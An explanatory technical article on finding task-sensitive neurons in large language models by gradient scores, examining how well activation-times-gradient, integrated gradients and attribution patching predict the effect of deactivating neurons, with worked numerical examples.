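# Finding task-sensitive neurons in large language models with gradients, and testing them by deactivation and fine-tuning

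## Neurons, tasks and the four claims made about them

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Models do many tasks this way, from labelling a review as favourable to writing a summary, and largely the same parameters serve all of them. Researchers studying task-sensitive neurons ask whether some of the small units inside a model matter more to a given task than the rest. They give each unit a score that estimates how much the model's error on the task's examples depends on it. They then select the units with the highest scores, alter them, and measure how performance changes.

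Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, applied the method to two open models, Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1, and concluded that task-specific neurons exist. Whether they are right depends partly on what "task-specific" means, because the word can cover several claims that require different evidence.

### What a neuron is

Both models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward network, which works on every position separately. Each of the two adds its output to the vector it received. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the plain feed-forward network as

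$$h = \sigma(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ is a table of weights with one column per neuron, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is a table of weights with one row per neuron. Between them, the nonlinear function σ acts on each number separately. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

A neuron is one hidden unit of this network, together with its incoming weights $k_j$ (column *j* of $W_{\text{in}}$) and its outgoing weights $v_j$ (row *j* of $W_{\text{out}}$). Its activation is the number $s_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j)$, and it adds the vector $s_j v_j$ to the layer's output. For example, if $x$ is (1, 2), the incoming weights are (3, −1) and the outgoing weights are (0.5, 0), then the weighted sum is 3 − 2 = 1. ReLU leaves it at 1, so the neuron adds (0.5, 0) to the output. The weights stay fixed,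 but the activation changes from token to token. For the next token the weighted sum may be negative, in which case the neuron adds nothing.

The layer's output is the sum of these contributions, so setting one activation to zero removes that neuron's term and leaves the other terms unchanged. But the layers above then receive a different vector, so their neurons may activate differently.

Many recent models, Llama-2-7b among them, use a gated version of the layer:

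$$h = \left(\text{SiLU}(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot (x W_{\text{in}})\right) W_{\text{out}}$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron now has a second set of incoming weights, $g_j$, and its activation is the product $\text{SiLU}(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot k_j)$. If the gate weights in the example are (−1, 1), the gate's sum is 1 and SiLU(1) is about 0.73, so the activation drops from 1 to about 0.73. A gate close to zero shuts the neuron off even when the other sum is large. The activation is still one number that multiplies one outgoing vector, so removing a neuron means the same thing as it does without a gate.

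Leng and Xiong give only the ungated formula and define a neuron as a column of either weight table. A column of $W_{\text{in}}$ corresponds to a hidden unit, but a column of $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the weights that produce one of the *d* numbers in the layer's output, to which every hidden unit contributes. Zhang and colleagues define a neuron as a hidden unit with its pair of weight vectors, and Leng and Xiong seem to mean this too when they later set a neuron's "activation value" to zero. They leave out the attention blocks because earlier work found much of a model's knowledge in the feed-forward layers.

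Llama-2-7b has 32 layers with 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 neurons in all.

### Tasks, loss and gradients

In this literature, a task is a dataset of prompts with right answers. Leng and Xiong used twelve tasks, six where the answer is a label (such as whether two sentences paraphrase each other) and six where it is a piece of text, such as a summary of a news article.

The loss on a task measures how badly the model predicts the right answers. For one example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, and researchers average this over the examples. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.4 gives 0.92. The loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy counts only whether the label is right, while the loss also rises when the model gives the right label with less confidence. Leng and Xiong compute their scores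 from the loss but judge their tests by accuracy and, for generated text, by Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer.

The gradient of the loss with respect to an activation is the rate at which the loss changes when that activation changes very slightly. For example, if raising the activation by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.002, the gradient is −0.2. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes this gradient for every neuron in a single backward pass through the model. Switching neurons off one at a time measures their effect directly, but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the computation required grows in proportion to the number of units tested. For Llama-2-7b, it would take 352,256 separate runs through the task's data.

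### The procedure

1. Score every neuron on the task's data. Leng and Xiong multiply the neuron's activation by the gradient and take the absolute value, which is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the activation were zero.
2. Rank the neurons and keep the top few per cent. Leng and Xiong keep 10 per cent, which in Llama-2-7b comes to about 35,000 neurons.
3. Intervene on the chosen neurons and measure performance.

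The two main interventions are deactivation and selective fine-tuning. In deactivation, researchers set the chosen neurons to zero or another replacement value while the model runs, then measure how far performance falls. In selective fine-tuning, they train only the chosen neurons on the task's examples, keeping all other parameters frozen, then measure how far performance rises. Either result means little without a comparison, because interfering with any 35,000 neurons is likely to have some effect. The usual comparison is the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

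### Four claims

A researcher who points to a neuron and connects it with a task may be making any of these claims:

1. *Sensitivity.* The neuron has a high score on the task's data.
2. *Need.* Without the neuron, the model does the task markedly worse.
3. *Specificity.* Without the neuron, the model does this task much worse and other tasks about as well as before.
4. *Sufficiency.* Training this neuron alone is enough for the model to learn the task.

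A hypothetical model can illustrate how the four claims differ. It labels film reviews as favourable or not with 90 per cent accuracy, and it solves sums written in English ("three plus four") with 80 per cent accuracy.

Neuron A slightly raises the model's confidence in the right label. On a typical review, the model's raw output for the right label exceeds its raw output for the wrong one by a margin of 3, and A contributes 1 of the 3. The loss at that margin is about 0.05. Switching A off reduces the margin to 2 and raises the loss to about 0.13. If few other neurons change the loss as much, A ranks near the top for film reviews. But the model still labels this review and others like it correctly without A, and accuracy stays at 90 per cent, so A is not necessary for the task even though the task is sensitive to it.

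The model needs neuron B to process any English sentence, perhaps because B helps later layers join pieces of words into whole words. Switching it off lowers accuracy to 55 per cent on the reviews, close to chance, and to 10 per cent on the sums. B is therefore sensitive and needed, but not specific. The review data alone could not have shown this lack of specificity. A search on film reviews ranks B high, as would a search on sums, so neurons found with one task must also be tested on the other.

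Neuron C activates on "not" and "hardly" and reverses the model's verdict on the words that follow. When C is deactivated, accuracy on reviews falls to 70 per cent and accuracy on sums doesn't change, so C is specific to reviews, at least judging by these two tasks. But C is not sufficient for labelling reviews. Training C alone in a copy of the model that has never learned the task raises accuracy only from 50 to 55 per cent. The copy also has to learn to tell "superb" from "dull", along with hundreds of other words of praise and blame, and a single neuron with a single outgoing vector can't encode all of that.

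Sufficiency can also hold where the other three claims fail, so the four are not strictly ordered by strength. Suppose several thousand neurons barely activate on reviews, have low scores, and can be switched off without harm. They still have many weights that training can change, so training them alone might well teach the model the task. Success in selective fine-tuning is therefore evidence of what a set of neurons can learn, and at most indirect evidence of what they were doing before.

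Published experiments study sets of neurons rather than single ones. The same definitions apply to sets, but a set may be necessary even if no single neuron in it is, because the others compensate when one is removed.

### Where the method came from

The idea of judging a unit by the effect of removing it dates from the 1980s and was first used to make networks smaller. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. They estimated this with a derivative to avoid a full pass through the training data for every unit. One of their small networks had to learn a rule with a single exception, and training produced one hidden unit for the rule and another for the exception. The rule unit, which accounted for fifteen cases, had an average relevance of 1.49, and the exception unit had 0.17. They also noticed, with some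 surprise, that performance often stayed above the required level after a hidden unit was removed, even without further training. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla used second derivatives to make a similar estimate for individual weights. Random deletion, which they tried for comparison, performed so badly that its curve would not fit on the same chart.

Saliency maps established gradients as a way to explain a network's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of an image classifier's score for a class with respect to every pixel. The resulting map shows the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Leng and Xiong cite this work for what they call the gradient attribution method, but it ranks parts of the input, and their formula for ranking neurons comes from pruning. Molchanov, Tyree and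 colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, scored the internal feature maps of image networks by the absolute value of activation times gradient and deleted those with the lowest scores. Pruning uses the bottom of the ranking, so the score only has to identify units that the network can spare. The search for task neurons uses the top, and a score that identifies spare units well may not identify task neurons well.

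Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, computed the score separately for each language pair that a translation model handled. They classed the neurons in the top 90 per cent of each layer by average score as "general" and used them for every pair. They assigned each remaining neuron to the pairs for which its score exceeded 70 per cent of its own highest score. Further training then used, for each pair, only the general neurons and those assigned to that pair. Across eight translation directions, the average BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 28.87 to 30.12 with no added parameters. The method addresses the problem of neuron B by comparing scores across languages, so a neuron that scores high for every pair goes into the general group instead of being assigned to particular pairs.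 However, scores alone do not establish that a pair needs a neuron.

Leng and Xiong first posted their paper in 2024 and published it in January 2025 at COLING, a conference on computational linguistics. Other researchers had already reported language-related neurons in multilingual models. Leng and Xiong argued that learning many languages is a case of learning many tasks, and asked whether task-related neurons also exist, whether they help explain how models learn several tasks at once, and whether they can be used to improve models. Their method follows the derivation in Xie and colleagues but drops the allocation step. Each task gets its own list of top-scoring neurons, and one neuron can appear on all twelve lists.

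The paper's abstract uses "task-sensitive" for the neurons picked out by the gradients, then "task-specific" for the same neurons after the deactivation and fine-tuning experiments. "Task-specific" is a stronger claim than the main experiments test. Those experiments compare the chosen neurons with random ones on the same task, which helps test whether the chosen neurons are necessary and sufficient for that task. Testing specificity requires deactivating one task's neurons and measuring performance on all the other tasks, and the paper reports this comparison in its appendix.

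## Activation times gradient: estimating what removal would do

Leng and Xiong rank neurons by the estimated effect of removing them, rather than the measured effect. If the estimate is poor, their top 10 per cent may not be the neurons whose removal has the largest effect.

### From removal to a product of two numbers

Take one neuron with activation $s$ on one token, and leave the rest of the model to respond to it as it normally would. The loss is then a function of a single number, $L(s)$, and removing the neuron changes it by

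$$\Delta L = L(0) - L(s)$$

A positive value means that removal makes the prediction worse.

A Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by its value and its derivatives there. Starting from the actual activation $s$ and moving to zero gives

$$L(0) = L(s) - s\,L'(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 L''(\xi)$$

where $L'$ is the gradient, $L''$ is the curvature (the rate at which the gradient itself changes), and ξ is some value between 0 and $s$. The last term is the remainder. With it the equation is exact, and without it only the first-order score is left:

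$$|\Delta L| \approx \left| s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \right|$$

If the activation is 2 and the gradient is −0.1, removing the neuron should raise the loss by an estimated 0.2. The estimate assumes that the slope of the loss stays constant as the activation goes to zero. A neuron with zero activation scores zero whatever its gradient, which is correct because switching it off changes nothing.

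Zhang and colleagues give the same expansion for any change to an activation. The error grows with the square of the change, so it is negligible when the change is small. But removing an activation changes it by its full value, so there is no general reason to expect a small error, and they warn that the effects of real interventions can differ from the first-order estimate.

The absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so Leng and Xiong's list can include neurons whose removal would improve the prediction. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) keep the sign. They differentiate the probability of the right answer instead of the loss, then average the signed product of activation and gradient over a task's training examples. They select the neurons with the highest averages, whose removal should lower that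 probability most. They use this score on seven open-weight models, including Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

### What the estimate saves

One forward pass gives every neuron's activation, and one backward pass gives every gradient, because backpropagation computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer above. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so scoring Llama-2-7b's 352,256 neurons on 1,000 examples takes about as much computation as 3,000 forward passes. Removing the neurons one at a time and rerunning the examples each time would take about 352 million forward passes.

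The gap widens if researchers want a neuron's effect at each position in the text separately. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such cases for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. At ten passes a second, testing them all would take more than eight years. They study attribution patching, a version of the estimate for swapping in an activation from a contrasting prompt. It covers all 2.7 billion cases with two forward passes and one backward pass.

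Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to shortlist neurons. They go down the ranking and measure each candidate's effect exactly, so a neuron with a high score and little effect wastes only one test. Missing a neuron with a large effect and a low score is more serious, because they may never test it. Leng and Xiong instead deactivate the top 10 per cent together and do not compare any single neuron's score with its effect.

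### A worked example: saturation

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, and three neurons contribute 3, 1.5 and −0.5 to its logit $z$, the raw output in favour of the right label. Then $z = 4$, the probability of the right label is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, or 0.982, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, or 0.018. The gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ is minus the probability of the wrong label, or −0.018. Each contribution adds directly to $z$, so all three neurons have this gradient, and each neuron's score is its contribution times 0.018.

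| Neurons removed | Logit left | Probability of right label | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.73 | +0.054 | +0.295 |
| Second | 2.5 | 0.92 | +0.027 | +0.061 |
| Third | 4.5 | 0.99 | −0.009 | −0.007 |
| First and second | −0.5 | 0.38 | +0.081 | +0.956 |

The estimate has the right sign each time, but for the first neuron it is less than a fifth of the actual change because the loss is saturated. At a logit of 4 the model is already confident, so the loss is near its lower limit of zero, where its curve is almost flat and the gradient is small. As the first neuron's activation falls from 3 to 0, the gradient grows in magnitude from −0.018 to −0.269, but the score uses the starting gradient for the whole change.

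Leng and Xiong's appendix describes the expansion as one "at" zero activation. Read literally, this requires the gradient with the neuron switched off, which would take a separate run per neuron and would give 0.807 here, far above the true figure of 0.295. A backward pass supplies the gradient at the actual activation, which gives 0.054. The true figure corresponds to the average gradient between zero and the actual activation. Integrated gradients, a score that takes more computation, approximate that average.

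Saturation can also distort the ranking of neurons, which is the only part of the scores that researchers use. Within this one example the ranking is correct, because saturation shrinks all three scores by the same factor. But a task's score averages over many examples, and the model is more confident on some than on others. Suppose that half of a task's examples have a logit of 4, and neuron P contributes 3 to each of them. On the other half the model is undecided, with a logit of 0, and neuron Q contributes 0.2 to each. Neither neuron is active on the other's examples. The gradient on an undecided example is −0.5, so Q's average score is 0.050, while P's is 0.027. Yet removing P raises the average loss by 0.148, almost three times the 0.052 increase from removing Q. Ranking by this score therefore tends to favour neurons that are active where the model is unsure or wrong.

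Differentiating the logit instead of the loss would remove the problem in this example. The estimates would be exactly 3, 1.5 and −0.5 for the individual neurons, and 4.5 for the first two together. Kramár and colleagues note that, for this reason, the linear estimate might work better for the difference between two logits. They report results for the log-probability instead, because a logit difference requires choosing one wrong answer when several may be plausible. Onami and colleagues differentiate the probability, which also saturates. For the first neuron, the estimated fall in probability is 0.053 and the actual fall is 0.251.

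### The reason given for dropping the remainder

Leng and Xiong drop the remainder, arguing that the second and higher derivatives of the activation function tend to be zero. Molchanov and colleagues, whose pruning work they build on, make a weaker version of this argument. They left the remainder out mainly because it requires a lot of computation, and added that ReLU encourages a smaller second-order term. ReLU is two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner between them.

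However, a neuron's own activation function is applied before $s$ is computed, so it doesn't affect how the loss depends on $s$. Any curvature in that dependence comes from later steps: the attention blocks and feed-forward networks of later layers, the normalisation between them, and the loss function itself. Kramár and colleagues therefore score neurons after the activation function, which makes the loss closer to a linear function of the value they score.

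In Llama-2-7b, the activation functions in later layers are SiLU, whose second derivative at zero is 0.5. The gated layer also multiplies two functions of the same input, which produces a curve even when both functions are linear. Even a piecewise linear model would have a curved loss. The worked example has no activation function after the three neurons, yet the remainder accounts for 0.241 of the first neuron's 0.295.

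The estimate can also be badly wrong when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A neuron affects the output directly, because the vector it adds is carried up to the last layer, and indirectly, through the later layers that read this vector. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the linear estimate makes the indirect effect 10 per cent too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-12B, an open model, on a prompt that asks for the country of a given city. For two of the neurons that the estimate underestimated most, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 times among neurons with a direct effect.

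### Removing tens of thousands of neurons at once

Leng and Xiong also assume that neurons are independent of each other. The derivation does not need this assumption for a single neuron, because the gradient includes the response of every later neuron to first order. The assumption matters when researchers remove several neurons together and use their separate scores to predict the combined damage.

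In the worked example, removing only the first neuron raises the loss by 0.295, and removing only the second raises it by 0.061, for a sum of 0.356. Removing both raises it by 0.956 and makes the classifier prefer the wrong label. Removing the second neuron has little effect while the first is in place, because the classifier is confident enough in the correct label that the loss curve is fairly flat. Once the first is gone, the curve is steeper, and removing the second adds another 0.661, about eleven times its effect alone. Each neuron's effect depends on whether the other is present, so a ranking can't capture it with a single fixed value.

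The first place where interaction appears in the mathematics is the second-order term of the expansion for a set $S$:

$$\Delta L(S) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} s_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} s_i s_j H_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ is how much neuron *i*'s gradient changes per unit change in neuron *j*'s activation. The terms where *i* and *j* are the same describe the curvature along each neuron's own activation, and the others describe interactions between pairs. In the example, the interaction between the first two neurons contributes 0.079, about as much as their two scores combined. Even with every second-order term included, the prediction for removing both is only 0.260, because the changes in activation are too large for a second-order expansion to be accurate. A set of 35,000 neurons has about 600 million pairs.

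*Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025), a paper on pruning weights, keeps the terms for pairs and develops a way to calculate them. Other pruning methods replace each second derivative with a product of two gradients, which takes much less computation, but the paper rejects this as too inaccurate.

Interaction can also make the joint effect smaller than the sum. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU($s_1 + s_2 - 1$), and both activations are 1. The output is 1, and removing either neuron or both brings it to zero, so the joint effect is half the sum of the separate effects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes both cases for individual weights. Two weights with small scores may have a large joint effect, and two with large scores may be partly redundant. Choosing only a small share of the model does not help much, because according to the paper, changing a few weights can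 still produce large higher-order terms if the curvature is concentrated on those weights.

Molchanov and colleagues acknowledged that a network's parameters depend on each other, but argued that every training step also assumes they are independent. However, a training step changes each weight very little, and the next step uses fresh gradients. Their experiments were also gradual. They removed one feature map at a time, trained the network a little, and recomputed the scores, whereas Leng and Xiong remove about 35,000 neurons at once.

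Better scores for single neurons would not solve this. In one experiment, Molchanov and colleagues measured the exact effect of removing each of 4,224 feature maps from an image network, then removed the maps in a fixed order without retraining or measuring again. Although removing some maps individually had lowered the loss, those removals did harm as they accumulated. Starting with these maps gave worse accuracy than starting with the maps whose removal had changed the loss least in either direction.

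### How close the estimate comes in practice

There is little direct evidence on whether errors like those in the worked example are typical for neurons in language models. Molchanov and colleagues compared the two rankings most thoroughly, but in image networks. On VGG-16, a network trained to recognise 200 species of bird, the rank correlation between scores and exact effects averaged 0.73 within a layer, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It ranged from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. Across all layers together, the correlation for raw scores was only 0.14, because their scale differs from layer to layer. Dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer raised it to 0.73. On a second network, trained on the much larger ImageNet, the same division raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.55. Ranking raw scores from different layers together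 therefore works poorly, at least in these networks.

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tests whether the linear estimate predicts both the size and the order of effects in a language model, using eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The experiment shrinks the whole vector that one token carries at one layer, by varying fractions, and compares the fall in the answer's log-probability with the linear prediction. Among the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median result was within about 10 per cent of the prediction. This is much better than the worked example would suggest. However, a median can hide a minority of large errors, which are the main risk when using the estimate to shortlist neurons. The estimate may be more accurate for a single neuron, which is a smaller component than a whole vector, because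 Kramár and colleagues mention a conjecture that linear estimates get worse for larger components.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests only whether the estimate has the right sign. Its units are the latents of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations using a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, gradient-based predictions matched the sign of the actual effect of removing a latent far more often than did predictions from probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations. Matching the sign is a modest standard, though, and the estimate in the worked example meets it in every row.

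The raw gradient can be unreliable even as a local measure, because in deep networks gradients can fluctuate erratically between nearly identical inputs, a problem known as gradient shattering. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) also uses a first-order estimate to choose neurons, since exact effects would take a forward pass for each neuron. To avoid gradient shattering, it replaces the raw gradient with a modified one, computed with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method. It cites earlier evidence that the modified gradient better predicts the effect of replacing activations.

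### The same number seen from the weights

The first-order score also equals a product of weights and their gradients. A feed-forward layer outputs $h = \sum_j s_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is neuron *j*'s vector of outgoing weights. Let $u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. By the chain rule, for one token,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = u \cdot v_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = s_j u$$

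Multiplying the first by $s_j$, and taking the dot product of the second with $v_j$, gives the same result:

$$s_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}$$

For instance, if a neuron has activation 1, outgoing weights (0.5, 0) and $u$ = (−0.2, 0.4), the gradient of its activation is −0.1, so its signed score is −0.1. The gradient of its outgoing weights is (−0.2, 0.4), and the dot product of that gradient with the weights is also −0.1. In a gated layer like Llama-2-7b's, the identity also holds for the incoming weights $k_j$, because the activation is proportional to them, but it fails for the gate weights. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) notes that activation times gradient has the same formula as SNIP, a pruning score for weights, with activations in place of the weights.

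Over a whole dataset, a weight's gradient is the sum of its gradients on all the tokens, so the identity holds for the sum of the signed scores. At a minimum of the loss on some data, every weight's gradient on that data is zero, so each neuron's signed scores add up to zero. To first order, switching off any neuron would then not change the average loss, and the whole effect of removal comes from the higher-order terms, which the score leaves out. This is why Le Cun, Denker and Solla ignored the first-order term and worked with second derivatives.

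*Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a review, remarks that a first-order score "seems odd" in view of that argument. Molchanov and colleagues' answer was that the signed scores average to zero but their absolute values do not. If the signed scores follow a normal distribution around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. Molchanov and colleagues found the average absolute value more informative for pruning, but it measures how much a neuron's influence varies from one example to the next rather than estimating how the average loss would change without the neuron. The same limitation applies to Leng and Xiong's scores if they computed them in the model whose neurons they deactivated, which they had already fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks.

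The identity also connects the score with training. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$\left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} \right\| \geq \frac{\left| s_j\, \partial L / \partial s_j \right|}{\| v_j \|}$$

In the small example, the score is 0.1 and the outgoing weights have length 0.5, so their gradient must have a length of at least 0.2, and its actual length is 0.45. On any one token, a neuron with a high score has a large gradient on its outgoing weights relative to their length. A large gradient doesn't guarantee a high score, because a gradient at right angles to the weights gives a score of zero. Fine-tuning also uses gradients to change weights, so picking neurons by this score partly picks those whose weights the task's data would change most at the start of training, regardless of what those neurons did before.

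## Scores that use a path or a contrasting prompt

The first-order score takes the gradient at a single point, the neuron's actual activation. Integrated gradients samples the gradient at several points between zero and that activation. The first-order score also compares the activation with zero, whereas attribution patching compares it with the same neuron's activation on another prompt.

### Integrated gradients

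To score a neuron this way, researchers set its activation to a fraction of its actual value, let the later layers respond, and take the gradient there. They repeat this for *m* evenly spaced fractions, average the gradients and multiply by the actual activation. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, give a formula that amounts to

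$$\text{IG}(s) = \frac{s}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} F'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\,s\right)$$

Here $F$ is the quantity to explain, such as the loss or the probability of the right answer, and $F'$ is its gradient with respect to the activation. With *m* = 1, the only sample is at the actual activation, so the formula gives the first-order score. With many steps, the average approaches the average slope of $F$ between zero and $s$. Multiplying that slope by $s$ gives exactly $F(s) - F(0)$, the neuron's effect on $F$.

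In the three-neuron example, removing the first neuron raises the loss by 0.295, but its first-order score is only 0.054. Ignoring the sign, the formula gives 0.185 with three steps, 0.259 with ten and 0.277 with twenty. The formula converges slowly because it samples each interval at the end nearest the actual activation, where this loss curve is flattest. Sampling the middle of each interval gives 0.288 with three steps and 0.294 with ten. With enough steps, the formula also ranks neurons P and Q from the previous section correctly.

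Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs. According to Onami and colleagues, Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the idea to internal neurons in 2019 and called it conductance, and Dai and colleagues adapted conductance to the feed-forward layers of transformers in 2022. Conductance moves the input in a straight line from a reference to its actual value, which changes each neuron's activation. Dai and colleagues instead scale the activation itself. They looked for "knowledge neurons" that store single facts, such as the capital of France, and then suppressed or amplified the highest-scoring neurons to check that they had a causal role. Later searches for neurons linked to social bias, languages and cultures follow the same steps.

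The method takes *m* forward and *m* backward passes instead of one of each, and these passes score only one neuron, because the path changes only that neuron's activation. Switching the neuron off takes a single forward pass and gives the exact effect, so integrated gradients with a separate path for every neuron are slower than the experiment they approximate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that ten-step paths for every attention head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. Llama-2-7b has 344 feed-forward neurons for every attention head. Onami and colleagues chose activation times gradient for their study because integrated gradients take so much computation.

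Sharing one path among many neurons takes much less computation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One scales all the activations in a layer together and takes *m* passes per layer. The other moves the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer, and takes *m* passes in total.

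But a neuron's score on a shared path no longer equals the effect of removing that neuron. If the three neurons in the example shrink to zero together, the average gradient has a size of 0.169, and their scores are 0.506, 0.253 and −0.084. These add up to 0.675, exactly the rise in loss from removing all three. Removing the first neuron alone raises the loss by 0.295, little more than half its score.

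Neither kind of path accurately predicts the effect of removing some other set of neurons. When the first and second neurons are removed together, separate paths predict a rise of 0.356 and the shared path predicts 0.759, but the actual rise is 0.956.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching needs two prompts that differ in one relevant respect. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built such pairs for 46 tasks. For agreement between subject and verb, one of their pairs is "the key is" and "the keys are": the model reads "the key" or "the keys" and has to predict the verb. The score of a neuron is

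$$(s - s')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial s}$$

where $s$ is its activation on the original prompt, $s'$ is its activation on the contrasting prompt, and $M$ is a measure of the output, with the gradient taken on the original prompt. The score estimates how far $M$ would fall if $s'$ replaced $s$. When $s'$ is zero, it reduces to activation times gradient.

Suppose one neuron detects that the subject is singular, and another detects that a verb should come next. Let $M$ be the log-probability of "is".

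| Neuron | Activation on "the key" | Activation on "the keys" | Gradient | Activation times gradient | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Verb comes next | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Activation times gradient ranks the verb neuron first, but attribution patching gives it a score of zero because its activation is the same on both prompts, so swapping it would change nothing. Han and colleagues add a second contrast by taking $M$ to be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". If the verb neuron raises both logits equally, the gradient of $M$ with respect to its activation is zero, so it would score zero even if its activation differed between the prompts.

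Li and colleagues contrast the possible answers to a single prompt. They turn each task into multiple-choice questions and define $F$ as the probability of the right letter among the four options. Earlier work used its probability among all the tokens in the vocabulary, which a neuron can raise by making the model more likely to answer with a letter, right or wrong. Such a neuron leaves the four-way probability unchanged. Li and colleagues also shuffle the options three times and add up the scores, so that a neuron that favours option B regardless of its content doesn't score high because B happens to be right.

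A contrasting prompt changes what the score measures. The model may well need the verb neuron, since without it the model might continue "the key" with "ring" instead of a verb. Attribution patching would still give this neuron a low score, because it detects only neurons that carry the difference between singular and plural. It would also give a low score to neuron B from the opening example, which the model needs for any English sentence. This helps researchers find task-specific neurons, but a low score no longer means that the model can do without the neuron.

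Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of contrasting prompt partly defines the task. In one of their tasks, the model reads that Nick and John were at a car dealership and that Nick offered somebody a nail, and it has to name John as the recipient. If the contrasting prompt replaces the second "Nick" with "Bob", the contributions of neurons that recognise names tend to cancel, while those of neurons that track which name has appeared twice remain. A different replacement would bring out different neurons. Many of the datasets that Leng and Xiong used, such as news articles to summarise, have no obvious contrasting version.

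Contrasting prompts also supply activations that the model really produces, whereas a neuron may never be at zero in normal use. They often change the activation less than setting it to zero does, which makes the linear estimate more accurate. In the worked example, lowering the first neuron's activation from 3 to 2 raises the loss by 0.030. The linear estimate is 0.018, or 59 per cent of the true effect, compared with 18 per cent for lowering the activation to zero.

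### Where the linear estimate fails inside a transformer

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching often underestimates the effect of query and key vectors. An attention block compares each token's query with the keys of the others, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much the token draws from each of the others. Suppose a head compares two tokens, and one scores higher by 6. Its weight is 0.998, where softmax is nearly flat. If a key from the contrasting prompt reduces the margin to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. The linear estimate used in attribution patching, which is based on the slope at the original margin, gives a drop of 0.015.

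Their repair computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. However, the repair applies only when the replaced component is a query or a key. A feed-forward neuron can affect the queries and keys of later layers, and the estimate of that effect still uses the gradient of a saturated softmax.

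A different fix, GradDrop, addresses cases where direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the earlier example, the direct effect was 1.0 and the estimated indirect effect was −0.99, leaving an estimate of 0.01 for a true effect of 0.1. If the indirect effect runs through a single later layer of a 32-layer model, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 1.0, and the averaged score rises to 0.042. This is about four times the plain estimate but less than half the true effect, so the neuron moves up the ranking but may not come near the top. Scoring Llama-2-7b this way takes 32 additional backward passes per pair of prompts.

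Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average scores over many prompts. Searches for task neurons usually score each neuron on a whole set of prompts, and Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for that case.

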